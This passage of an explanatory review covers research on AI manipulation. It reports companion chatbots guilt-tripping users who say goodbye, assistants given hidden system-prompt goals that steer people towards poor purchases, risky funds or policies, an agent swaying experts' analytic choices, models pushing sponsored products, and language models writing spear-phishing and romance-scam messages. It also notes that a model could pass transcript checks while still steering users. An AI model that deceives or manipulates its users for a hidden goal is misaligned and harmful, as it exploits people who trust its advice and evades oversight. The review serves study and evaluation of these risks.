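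Imitation plausibly explains some of the worst examples. The researchers picked popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, and a character written as jealous will act jealous. The companion that threatened suicide was a user-created character based on someone in a book who had a mental illness. Still, the company decides which characters to promote and whether a character may ignore a goodbye.

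Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave without discouraging them. Its owner is a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal commitment to a social purpose, and at the time it sold no premium extras. The researchers chose it because they expected it to behave differently, and they take the result to support the view that an app's purpose shapes its behaviour. That is reasonable, but one app can't isolate the cause, because Flourish also has a different subject, a different chatbot personality and probably different instructions. The rates for the other five apps don't closely follow their business models either. Chai carried advertising and had the lowest rate of the five, while Replika and Character.ai carried none and had rates about twice as high.

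Evidence of deliberate design is clearer in features outside the conversations, because developers have to build those features, while a language model might pick up guilt trips from its training data. Rauh and colleagues manually examined five companion apps, including Replika, and found substantial dark patterns in all of them that served engagement or revenue. For example, when a user closes a chat, HiWaifu shows a pop-up suggesting similar characters, and Linky has daily tasks and slot-machine games.

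### What keeps people talking

De Freitas and colleagues tested the tactics in three experiments with a total of 3,458 American adults (3,300 according to the abstract). In one experiment, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, which ran on GPT-4. Each person then had to send a farewell, and the researchers randomly assigned them a kind goodbye or one of five manipulative messages in reply. Participants could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

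In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange with an invented company's app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

| Reply to the farewell | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Something to miss | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressing for an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
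| Too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Hurt | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five messages kept people longer than the ordinary goodbye. The paper's headline figure of up to 14 times more engagement refers to the number of messages people sent after Jessie wrote that there was one more thing to say. The multiple is large because hardly anybody answers an ordinary goodbye. In absolute terms, the hook added about three messages and 82 seconds. Some of this increase comes from the wording, since "one more thing" invites people to ask what it is. Participants also said goodbye because the experiment told them to, so some may not have been in a hurry to leave.

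An extra 82 seconds per farewell can still matter to a company. If one conversation in eight contains a farewell, the hook lengthens the average conversation by about ten seconds, which adds up to some 2,800 hours per million conversations. An A/B test that measured time spent could easily detect that increase and favour the hook.

The hook kept people chatting by making them curious. In an experiment with 1,160 people, it raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 points out of 100, while expected enjoyment of continuing was about 57 with or without it. The cruder messages worked partly by making people angry, which led them to write more, for example to tell the chatbot off, but not to stay longer. Guilt explained none of the effect, perhaps because people feel little loyalty to a chatbot after 15 minutes. This evidence about emotions is weaker than the evidence about behaviour, because people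 rated their feelings after they had finished chatting and may have inferred from having stayed that they were curious.

Politeness also helped keep people in the conversation. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing after a manipulative message. Three quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% did so courteously or otherwise softened their replies. After Jessie grabbed one person by the arm, the person offered to come back after eight that evening.

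The message meant to keep users from leaving was as effective after a five-minute chat as after a 15-minute one, so the tactic needs hardly any user model. The app only has to recognise a goodbye, because the same message works on people it has no information about.

The table's last column shows how the tactics could hurt a company. Restraint and hurt made people much more likely to say they would quit the app and warn others about it, and to think the company deserved to be sued. The hook, which kept people longest, had no significant effect on any of these, although people did rate it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. The abstract's claim that the tactics which extend use also drive customers away is therefore true of restraint and hurt but not of the hook. Competition might get rid of restraint, but it gives companies little reason to drop the hook, which strengthens the case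 for legal limits.

Whether the hook is manipulative depends on whether the chatbot has something more to say. Friends often say "one more thing" on the doorstep, and they usually have something in mind. A chatbot can produce the line first and invent the rest if the user asks. In that case the hook misleads the user into thinking there is something to wait for, just after they have said they want to leave.

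### Four weeks with a warmer or colder model

These experiments measured behavior over minutes, but researchers from the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute followed people for a month in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). They used steering to make five versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, ranging from one that was formal and distant to one that joked, claimed feelings and showed interest in a relationship. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version, which they talked to for five to ten minutes every weekday. Another 1,506 people talked to a model only once.

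At first, people found the warm versions more engaging than the cold ones by 11 points out of 100. By the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people tired of the warm models and slowly came to like the cold ones. Meanwhile, participants rated each week how sad they felt when the conversations ended, a sign of attachment. Those with warm models scored 6 points higher on average, and their scores rose faster. Yet they felt less understood by the model as the month went on. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting the AI more while liking it less, a pattern psychologists know from addiction.

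The comparison with addiction needs care. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, and people can be sad to lose things they aren't addicted to. The researchers classed 23% of participants as wanting the model more while liking it less, but random changes in ratings would put some people in that group anyway. Better evidence is that about one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who got a warm model instead of a cold one. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies, which found that people form meaningful bonds with robots and chatbots but that the studies don't establish true attachment or a behavioural addiction.

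At the end of the trial, participants could say goodbye to their model, which took a little extra time. Among those who had talked to it daily, 44% did, compared with about 28% of those who had talked to it once. People were not assigned to these two groups at random, so other differences between them may have contributed. The tuning made no significant difference to the average goodbye rate. Moderately warm models got the most goodbyes, but the coldest got a surprising number too, and 16% of the people who said goodbye to the coldest model felt worse afterwards, about five times the rate for any other version.

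The tuning also made no difference to how helpful people found the model, or to their emotional and social health after a month. Warm models improved people's mood slightly more right after a conversation, but this advantage shrank. Giving the model a memory of earlier conversations had little effect on attachment, as in the relationship-advice experiment described earlier. People noticed the memory, but even without it they felt that warm models were more tailored to them, so a friendly manner can partly substitute for a user model in making someone feel known.

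The trial also bears on training with user ratings, since ratings from a single conversation catch the warm model at its most appealing.

### Do companions relieve loneliness?

Companion apps make large claims about their benefits. Rauh and colleagues quote Replika's promise of better mental well-being and Paradot's promise of "solace". There is decent evidence that a conversation can help for a while. In earlier work with Stefano Puntoni, the three researchers who audited the farewells found that AI companions reduce loneliness, mainly, they concluded, because users feel heard. Moen (2026), in *do ai companions make loneliness worse?*, a research review published on an app maker's website, reports that a short session reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person.

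The interviews make this easier to believe. One woman, lonely on a trip, sent her companion a photo of where she was. It recommended a nearby restaurant and claimed to have eaten there on a business trip. She knew it had made up the story, but said she no longer felt lonely in that moment. Another participant thought the $40 he paid was worth it because talking to his companion about his autism helped his mental health.

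The evidence for lasting relief is much weaker. Moen describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults in which heavier use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness later, and lonelier people also turned to chatbots more. Loneliness and chatbot use could each increase the other, or a third factor, such as illness or a move to a new city, could drive both. The four-week randomised trial found no lasting benefit from a warmer model, but it had no group that went without AI. Its participants also came from the general population, and people who are badly isolated may have more to gain.

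In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, met more people in person and spent more time socialising. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they resumed using AI. Participants said they had asked other people for help with things they would normally have used AI for. The study didn't test companion apps, since 84% of participants used AI mostly for productivity, and participants may have expected to feel better because they knew they were giving something up. The results still suggest that an assistant can take the place of human contact even if it isn't designed to keep people talking.

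Users who bond with a companion are also exposed to the company's decisions. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports that some users grieve when an update changes their companion's personality. De Freitas and colleagues mention similar reactions after Replika removed erotic role-play. Such grief is evidence that the relationships mattered to these users.

None of these benefits depends on discouraging users from leaving. If companion apps relieve loneliness by making users feel heard, they can do that and still let users leave when they say goodbye.

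### Do general assistants try to keep users?

In the survey before the four-week trial, a third of participants had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general assistants such as ChatGPT rather than companion apps.

In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested 14 general models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral. They wrote 660 prompts meant to provoke six kinds of behaviour: favouring the developer's brand, retaining users, sycophancy, posing as human, producing harmful content, and changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rephrasing it. Three AI judges rated the replies. On average, they found attempts to retain users in 77% of the relevant tests, from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B.

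These numbers measure something different from the audit's, so the higher figures don't necessarily mean worse behaviour. DarkBench counts a reply as user retention if it tries to create a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what the chatbot is. A model could score 97% and still accept every goodbye politely. The prompts also invited the behaviour, so 77% doesn't estimate how often it happens in ordinary use. The differences between models are more informative, though all 14 models are now old.

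Kirk and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to rate, from 1 to 10, how strongly 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 sought a relationship with the user. Scores rose by almost a point a year. The median model from 2025 was about as warm as their Llama model at a steering strength of 0.28, where 1 was the warmest version in the trial. Attachment peaked at 0.5 and fell at full strength. Ordinary assistants were therefore getting closer to the level of warmth that creates the most attachment.

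Six of the 16 young adults Chen and Hiniker interviewed had their relationships with general assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. One man told his ChatGPT companion that he was tired of studying. It replied that this made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life got better, and he began asking what was worrying it. Users can ask an assistant to play a partner, so replies like this don't show how ChatGPT treats everyone. The same companion was gentler when he left for school, telling him to enjoy his day and to come back that night and tell it how everything had gone.

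## Assistants given a hidden goal: choices about money, health and policy

Manipulation is easy to notice when a companion begs its user to stay. It is harder to notice in advice, because an assistant can recommend a fitness tracker in the same words whether it does so for the user's sake or the manufacturer's. A *hidden goal* is an aim that somebody gives an assistant without telling its user. Setting one takes no special training. A company that builds a product on a language model writes a system prompt, which users normally can't see, and a sentence there can replace the user's interests in *V* with someone else's.

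Google DeepMind ran the largest of the experiments described here and published it in March 2026. Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 people, covering three subjects (public policy, finance and health) in each of three countries (the UK, the US and India).

### Gemini against a set of slanted cards

Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy studies they rated a proposal such as letting the police use live facial recognition. In the finance studies they divided an imaginary £1,000 (or the local equivalent) between a stable fund and a risky one. In the health studies they chose between two supplements, one of which worked better but had worse or less certain side effects.

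Participants then learned more about the subject in one of three ways. Some talked to a Gemini model that had a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy, and instructions to use particular manipulative techniques. Others talked to a Gemini model that had the same hidden goal but was told not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. The rest read static information cards. The cards also favoured one side, so the experiment measures the effect of a conversation beyond that of one-sided written material.

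Participants then gave their view again. The researchers counted a belief as *strengthened* if someone who started neutral or on the favoured side moved at least half of the remaining distance, for example from 60 to 80. They counted it as *flipped* if someone who started on the other side crossed the midpoint.

Beliefs are easy to change, so the researchers also offered participants two actions. The first was free: signing a petition, or asking to speak to a financial or health adviser. For the second, participants could use some of their bonus money to donate to a campaign group, stake it on their investment plan, or give it up for a few days' supply of the supplement. They learned only at the end that the groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious.

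These percentages are calculated from the paper's counts, with the three countries combined.

| Outcome | Told to manipulate | Hidden goal only | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Policy: belief flipped | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: signed petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Policy: donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 49% | 42% | 17% |
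| Finance: belief flipped | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 20% | 19% | 17% |
| Finance: staked bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health: belief strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Health: belief flipped | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 21% | 21% | 20% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

In finance, both versions of Gemini changed far more people's minds than the cards did, and made people more willing to stake their bonus. In policy, both had a larger effect than the cards on beliefs and petitions, but the difference in donations was not statistically significant. In health, only the version with manipulative instructions flipped more beliefs than the cards. The version with just a hidden goal strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did.

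Akbulut and colleagues conclude that manipulation was highly effective in finance and least effective in health. They report each result as an odds ratio comparing Gemini with the cards. For flipped beliefs, the ratio was 3.44 in finance, 2.10 in policy and 1.42 in health when Gemini had manipulative instructions, and 3.05, 1.83 and 0.79 when it had only the goal. But these ratios also depend on how well the cards worked. The finance cards strengthened only 17% of beliefs and the health cards 58%, perhaps because the researchers presented the health cards as reviews from focus groups. Gemini with manipulative instructions strengthened a slightly higher percentage of beliefs in health than in finance or policy.

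Gemini may also have been less persuasive on health. The researchers suspect that its safety training made it stick closely to the information in its instructions. Participants found its health advice repetitive and rated the goal-only version 2.7 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 3.9 in finance.

The financial result shows that a conversation made people more confident in their plans, but not that it cost them money. People who staked their bonus could double it, keep it or lose half. If those outcomes were equally likely, a £1 stake would return £1.17 on average, so staking it would not have been a mistake. The measure also counts people who staked money on either fund.

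### Do countries differ in susceptibility?

Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants were more likely to take both the free and the costly action in the policy and health tasks, although their existing beliefs strengthened less often. The UK and the US differed on five of 12 outcomes; for instance, Americans were more likely than Britons to donate after the policy task.

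Akbulut and colleagues take this as a reason to test models in every country where people will use them. The advice is sensible, but these comparisons don't show that AI manipulates people more easily in one country than another, because they combine everyone in a country, including the people who read cards. The comparison would look the same if Indian participants were more willing to sign petitions no matter who asked. The policies and funds also varied between countries. A test of susceptibility would measure the difference between Gemini's effect and the cards' effect in each country, then compare those differences.

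### More manipulation, about the same influence

To measure propensity, the researchers had another language model check Gemini's replies in the policy conversations for eight *manipulative cues*, including appeals to guilt or fear, false urgency, and maligning a group of people. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies when Gemini was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was given the goal but not told to manipulate.

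The first version used cues more than three times as often as the goal-only version, yet its effects on policy beliefs and actions were not significantly larger on any measure. Across all three subjects, it did significantly better on three of 12 outcomes. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that how often a model uses the cues (propensity) does not reliably predict how much it changes beliefs and actions (efficacy), and that evaluators must measure both.

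That conclusion is right, but manipulation most likely adds something to a one-sided conversation, even if it adds much less than the conversation achieves by itself. The version told to manipulate did at least slightly better on all 12 outcomes, which would be surprising if the instructions made no difference. For flipped policy beliefs, the measured gap was about 3 points, and the sample can't rule out a true gap of 9. The extra influence may not come from the cues, though, since only the goal-only version was told not to deceive.

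The results for particular cues are even harder to interpret. People were less likely to move towards Gemini's position in conversations where it appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely where it maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources of information. Appeals to guilt might backfire, or Gemini might make them when it is already failing to persuade someone.

Such a correlation can mislead, as an invented example shows. Fifty receptive people each have a 60% chance of changing their minds, and 50 stubborn people each have a 20% chance. An appeal to guilt adds 5 percentage points to either chance, and the model uses it on 10 of the receptive people and 30 of the stubborn ones. On average, 35% of the people who hear the appeal change their minds, compared with 47% of the others. The appeal looks counterproductive, even though it makes both groups more likely to change their minds, because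 the model used it mostly on stubborn people. To find out what effect guilt has, researchers would have to assign it at random.

### What a transcript can't show

Experiments with thousands of people are slow and expensive, so developers would like to rely on cheaper tests. Gausen lists several, including checking whether a model refuses to influence people, running conversations with simulated users, having experts try to provoke bad behaviour, and having companies monitor their chat logs. These tests mostly examine what a model writes.

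A test that counted manipulative cues would have rated one version of Gemini more than three times as manipulative as the other, although the two had similar effects on people's policy views. A developer could train an assistant to avoid every appeal to guilt and fear, and it could pass the test but still steer people by choosing which true things to mention.

Reading transcripts is still worthwhile, because frightening people with exaggerated dangers is wrong whether or not it works. Transcripts can also reveal a hidden goal if the tester reads them in pairs. The tester gives the model opposite goals, presents the same user each time, and checks whether the advice reverses, which can expose the goal even if no single reply looks suspicious. However, this requires control of the system prompt, which outside researchers don't have for most commercial products.

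The cue counts are uncertain. The AI judge was 95% accurate on clear examples, but only 57% accurate on a harder set of replies that an earlier judge had flagged. Akbulut and colleagues note that experts agreed with the AI judge more than they did with ordinary people, but their agreement with the judge was only 0.15, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. People find it hard to agree on whether a sentence warns of a danger or exaggerates it.

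Another problem is that cues appeared more than twice as often when language models played the participants as they did with real people. With simulated users, they appeared in 64.5% of replies from the version told to manipulate and 22.3% from the goal-only version. Some of the increase may come from harsher prompts, which the researchers could use because no real person would read the replies.

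### Choices with a right answer

DeepMind's participants chose between options that each had some merit. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), one option was clearly the best, and the assistant tried to talk people out of it. Each of the 233 participants worked through three imagined situations involving either purchases or emotional problems.

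For a purchase, such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss medication, the best option met the buyer's needs within budget. Of the other three, one showed signs of a scam (a low price, hardly any reviews and pre-order-only sales), one exceeded the budget with features the buyer did not need, and one looked cheap but required a subscription. For an emotional problem, such as a fight with a close friend, the best option was to do something constructive, and the others were avoidance, venting and self-blame.

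Participants rated the four options, talked to an adviser for at least ten turns, and rated them again. All the advisers ran on GPT-4o and had the participant's scores from a personality questionnaire. The neutral adviser had instructions to serve the user. The manipulative adviser had a scoring system that gave 100 points for steering the user to one particular poor option, 50 for either of the other poor ones, and 0 for the best. This scoring system is a clear example of a hidden *V*. A third adviser had the same scoring system plus a list of psychological tactics.

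| Change in the preferred option | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: towards a poor option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: towards a poor option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives different figures for purchases, 35.8% for the neutral adviser and 62.3% for the manipulative one, which would reduce the gap from 33 points to 26.5. The journal *PNAS* published a later version in September 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), the two manipulative advisers in that version multiplied the odds of preferring a poor option by roughly five to eight, with shifts of up to 38 points for purchases and 20 for emotional problems. The effect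 is large in all of these analyses, though its size varies.

Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden goal is enough and that tactics add nothing. Their experiment is weaker evidence for this than DeepMind's. The adviser without the list of tactics was still told to reason about the user's emotions, and about the weaknesses that go with their personality, before choosing a strategy, so the experiment didn't test a hidden goal alone. The groups were also small, with about 38 people each for purchases, so the list could have added 10 points without the researchers detecting it.

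The tactics may have made the adviser's hidden goal easier to notice. Among people who discussed purchases, 5 (13%) of those with the manipulative adviser mentioned, without being asked, that it seemed to have ulterior motives, compared with 11 (29%) of those whose adviser also had the tactics. With so few people, the difference may be chance. If it is real, a company would have a practical reason to give its adviser a hidden goal without the tactics.

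Most people did not notice the manipulation. For purchases, 87% described the manipulative adviser as helpful, as did 79% of those whose adviser had the tactics and 97.5% of those with the neutral one. DeepMind's participants made the same kind of mistake. In finance, they gave the goal-only Gemini an average of 3.8 out of 5 when rating whether its main priority was to help them make the best decision for themselves. Satisfaction surveys would have missed the problem in both experiments, as thumbs-up ratings did in the simulation of training on user approval.

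The financial effects in the two experiments look similar in size, but they were measured against different baselines. Goal-only Gemini flipped 27 points more beliefs about funds than DeepMind's cards did. Because the cards pushed in the same direction as Gemini, this gap leaves out whatever one-sided information achieves without conversation, which suits the question of what AI adds to ordinary propaganda. In Sabour's experiment, the manipulative adviser moved 33 points more people towards a poor purchase than the neutral one did. The neutral adviser led many people to the best option, so the gap includes the good advice that the other group missed. That design suits the question of what users lose when an adviser they trust works for somebody else.

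### Experts who follow a coin flip

The people in these experiments had no special knowledge of the choices they faced, and professionals might resist better. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that an AI agent does the work while the expert keeps the decisions that matter. The paper it summarizes, *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, tested that assumption with 50 specialists in working out cause and effect from data.

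Each specialist worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to analyse a farm advice programme for an invented cooperative, and recommended whether to expand or discontinue it. The analysis involved four choices on which experts could reasonably disagree, such as how to measure productivity and which statistical method to use. A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour for each choice. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that a hidden system prompt instructed the agent to argue honestly, not alter the data, and change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way.

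The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with about 50% if the agent's preference had made no difference. Many of them may have had no preference and saved time by accepting a reasonable suggestion. But that doesn't explain why specialists who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed.

The agent also had a randomly chosen preference about the final recommendation, which raised the chance of that recommendation by 17 percentage points, but the effect was not statistically significant. The earlier choices seem to have mattered more. The cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3–4%, and the choice of measure and method could affect whether the programme appeared to reach it. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's preferences on the four choices correctly predicted 82%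 of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. An agent can thus influence a conclusion without arguing for it, by influencing several of the technical choices that lead to it.

More than half of the specialists felt that the recommendation was more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

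Whether this counts as manipulation depends on the definition. It looks like rational persuasion because the agent gave honest reasons that an expert could check. But the specialists didn't know that the agent would have argued just as well for the other side if the coin had landed differently. Someone who knew that would presumably give its arguments less weight. On the hidden-influence view, the concealed preference matters even if every sentence is true.

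The difference between 86% and 50% is too large to be explained by the study's small size or by the researchers registering their analysis plan after 17 participants had started. A more important qualification is that the agent was useful, so telling experts to ignore it would be bad advice. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports serious flaws in 6% of the analyses done with AI and 55% of those done without it, and the AI group also worked faster.

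The danger is greater when many experts use the same model. Suppose 100 teams each face a debatable choice between two equally attractive options. If they decide independently, about 50 will choose each. If they all use an agent that favors the same option and follow it 86% of the time, about 86 will choose that option, and their agreement will look like evidence for it. This could happen without a hidden goal, because models also acquire preferences in training.

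The researchers suggest that agents should present the strongest case for each option, or ask for the user's view before giving their own. The first idea seems better. Specialists who had already taken a side often gave it up when the agent disagreed, so stating a view first is not much protection.

### When an advertiser supplies the goal

The obvious commercial use of a hidden goal is selling. *The Perfect Exploitation Engine*, a blog post by sacredloopjason, describes a test of 23 models that researchers at Princeton and the University of Washington published in April 2026. Eighteen of the models recommended a more expensive sponsored product more than half the time, even when a cheaper and better one existed. GPT-5.1 brought up sponsored alternatives in 94% of cases where the user had already chosen something else. These figures measure how often models promote sponsored products, not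 how many people would then buy them.

The best evidence here on actual spending is DeepMind's supplement trial, in which participants believed they were spending their own bonus. Gemini sold hardly more than the cards did. The share of participants who paid was 11.0% when Gemini had manipulative instructions, 9.9% when it had only the goal, and 9.7% when participants read cards. Neither difference from the cards was statistically significant, although the manipulative version had reversed more preferences than the cards had. Sabour and colleagues found much larger effects, but nobody in their experiment spent anything. An adviser may find it easier to change which product people like than to make them pay for one. However, Gemini performed worst on supplements, so this result is weak evidence that AI can't sell products.

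Companies have so far announced open advertising rather than assistants that secretly promote products. In January 2026 OpenAI said it would test advertisements in ChatGPT for American adults on the free version and its cheapest subscription. It promised to label the advertisements, keep them separate from the answers, prevent them from influencing the answers, and keep conversations private from advertisers. It also said it would not show them to users it believed to be under 18, or next to conversations about health, mental health or politics, and that users could turn off personalised advertising.

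In December 2025 Meta began using people's conversations with its AI assistant to help choose the posts and advertisements they see on services such as Facebook and Instagram, though not at first in the EU or the UK. Someone who talks to the assistant about hiking may then see advertisements for boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about subjects such as religion, politics, health or sexual orientation for this purpose. Anthropic, by contrast, said in February 2026 that Claude would carry no advertising, because advertising incentives would conflict with being helpful.

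There is a good case for disclosed advertising. It pays for a service that many people could not otherwise afford, and search engines have worked this way for decades. Readers know what an advertisement is for and can discount it. Sabour and colleagues note that advertisers have to disclose sponsorship and answer for false claims, and that consumers expect them to be selling something, whereas people take an assistant's recommendation as unbiased. A labelled advertisement for running shoes under an answer about running is not manipulative by any of the accounts discussed earlier, as long as the answer would have been the same without it.

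That condition is hard for anyone outside the company to check. Labelling advertisements doesn't reveal when the assistant has left out a cheaper product. A company could also keep its promise in every reply and still lose the separation over time. If it chooses between two versions of a model partly by advertising revenue, it may favour the one whose answers lead people towards things they can buy, just as OpenAI's tests favoured the model that flattered people.

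Keeping conversations private from advertisers gives users some protection, but the company still holds the user model and can use it to decide which users see which advertisements. An advertiser doesn't need to know that a woman has been asking about her divorce if the company will show her the advertiser's advertisement that evening. Excluding sensitive subjects also helps, but a model can infer sensitive facts from conversations about other subjects.

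Disclosing a bias may also protect people less than defenders of disclosure assume. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* describes experiments in which more than 2,500 people wrote about issues such as the death penalty using an AI writing tool whose suggestions favoured one side. Their opinions moved towards that side, even when they were told about the bias before or after writing. A suggestion that appears in the middle of someone's sentence is harder to discount than a labelled box below an answer, so the result is mainly evidence against relying on disclosure when the bias is in the answer itself. In that case, a notice that "recommendations may reflect commercial partnerships" would probably do little good.

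### Company thresholds for manipulation

Leading developers publish safety frameworks, in which they name dangerous abilities and say what they will do if a model acquires them. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have moved in opposite directions on manipulation.

DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. In its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached this threshold. The March 2026 evaluation extends the experiments behind that report.

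OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, listed persuasion as one of four risk categories, and OpenAI rated GPT-4o a medium risk in it. The April 2025 version dropped the category. OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through its rules on how models behave, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

OpenAI's choice to address persuasion through rules about use is easier to defend than it may seem. The ability to persuade comes with the ability to explain things well, and the damage depends on who sets the goal and how many people the assistant reaches. In both DeepMind's and Sabour's experiments, the same model could help or mislead depending on a few lines of instructions. Rules about use address those instructions directly, unlike a threshold for ability.

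A threshold obliges a company to measure. Without DeepMind's, the experiment with 10,101 people might not have been run. But a threshold is hard to apply. An odds ratio of 3.44 compared with a set of cards doesn't show how close a model is to causing severe harm, and the same model gave quite different results for investments and supplements. The threshold also concerns large-scale misuse, so an assistant could cost each of its users a few pounds a month in bad purchases without coming near it. Rules about use have a different weakness, because a company writes them mainly for its customers and can change them when its business changes.

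## Social engineering of people by AI systems

The advisers in those experiments had hidden goals, but people had chosen to talk to them, whereas a fraudster usually has to start the conversation. In social engineering, the attacker tends to research the target, then invent a *pretext* (a false identity and a reason for getting in touch), build trust, and finally make a request, such as for a password or a payment. *Phishing* does this with deceptive messages, which attackers often send to thousands of people at once. *Spear phishing* targets a particular person and uses facts about them.

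A user model makes the first two stages take much less work. A language model can collect what someone has posted, infer what they left out, and suggest a message whose sender and subject would seem normal to them. Building trust mostly takes time, and a chatbot can keep a conversation going for a long time, though a memory of earlier conversations helps. The request stage changes least, because the attacker still needs a way to use the password or collect the money.

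Cheaper research makes more people worth attacking. In an invented example, a successful fraud brings in £50 on average, and using personal details raises the chance of success from 2% to 10%. The details therefore add £4 to the expected takings per target. A criminal who has to pay someone £10 to research each target will save spear phishing for rich people and company accountants. If a model does the research for 10p, targeting almost anyone is worthwhile.

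### Do people click?

Attempts to automate spear phishing are older than chatbots. The 2026 paper *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* describes a tool by Seymour and Tully that picked promising targets on social media and wrote messages about topics from their timelines. Between 30% and 66% of targets clicked, nearly triple the success rate of traditional attacks. However, in Lohn and Jackson's 2022 model of the threat, AI matched human experts' 30% click rate only under optimistic assumptions about its abilities.

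A trial two years later produced a much higher figure. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding and colleagues divided 101 participants into four groups and counted how many clicked a link in the email they received.

| Email | Clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Arbitrary existing phishing email | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
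| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| AI with some human help | 56% |

The AI's research produced accurate and useful information about 88% of the targets, and a wrong profile for only 4%.

The measured gap between the AI's emails and the arbitrary ones was 42 percentage points, but with about 25 people in each group, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 65. Even 20 points would be a large effect. The finding that AI equalled the experts is much less certain, because with so few people, either side could be 25 points better without it showing in the results.

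The trial also can't show how much of the gain came from personal research. The arbitrary emails lacked personal details, but they also differed from the AI's in their writing and pretext. To isolate the effect of the research, a trial would need another group that received emails from the same model, written just as carefully but without any information about the recipient. The political experiments included a comparison of this kind, in which personal data added about half a point.

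Personal details may well matter more in phishing than in political persuasion, though this is an inference rather than a measured result. A voter can judge an argument about taxes regardless of whom it was written for, but someone reading an unexpected email first has to decide whether it is genuine, and a correct reference to their own work is evidence that it is.

Click rates also vary widely between trials. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), Heiding and Lermen tested AI-written phishing emails on 108 older volunteers, and 11% fell for them. The emails and recruitment also differed from those in other trials, so this result doesn't show that older people are harder to fool.

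Such trials are rare because researchers have to deceive people to run them. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) avoids this by having people rate emails instead of receiving them. One group saw three spear-phishing emails written by AI, another saw three real ones from an industry database, and both saw two harmless emails. The ratings show how suspicious the emails look relative to each other, but people probably read an email more carefully when asked to judge it than when it arrives in their inbox.

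### Fraud that takes weeks

In *romance baiting*, the fraudster befriends or courts someone online for weeks before proposing a fake investment. Criminal groups run many of these schemes from compounds where trafficked workers write the messages. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) is based partly on interviews with 145 insiders and five victims. It reports that scam organisations already use language models widely, and that 87% of the labour consists of routine conversation that a model could take over.

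The researchers also ran a week-long experiment in which participants did not know whether they were chatting with a person or a model. Participants trusted the model more, and 46% did what it eventually asked, compared with 18% for the human operators. An ethical study can't ask people for their savings, so the 46% is weak evidence of how many would hand over money. The comparison with human operators is more useful because it suggests that automating the friendship wouldn't make it less convincing.

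This fits the companion studies, in which a warm manner led users to become attached to an AI even when it had no memory of earlier conversations. Gausen divides AI influence into deception, persuasion and relationship-seeking, and romance baiting uses all three. It depends most on the relationship, because victims would reject the same investment if a stranger proposed it on the first day.

### An agent that lied to a maintainer

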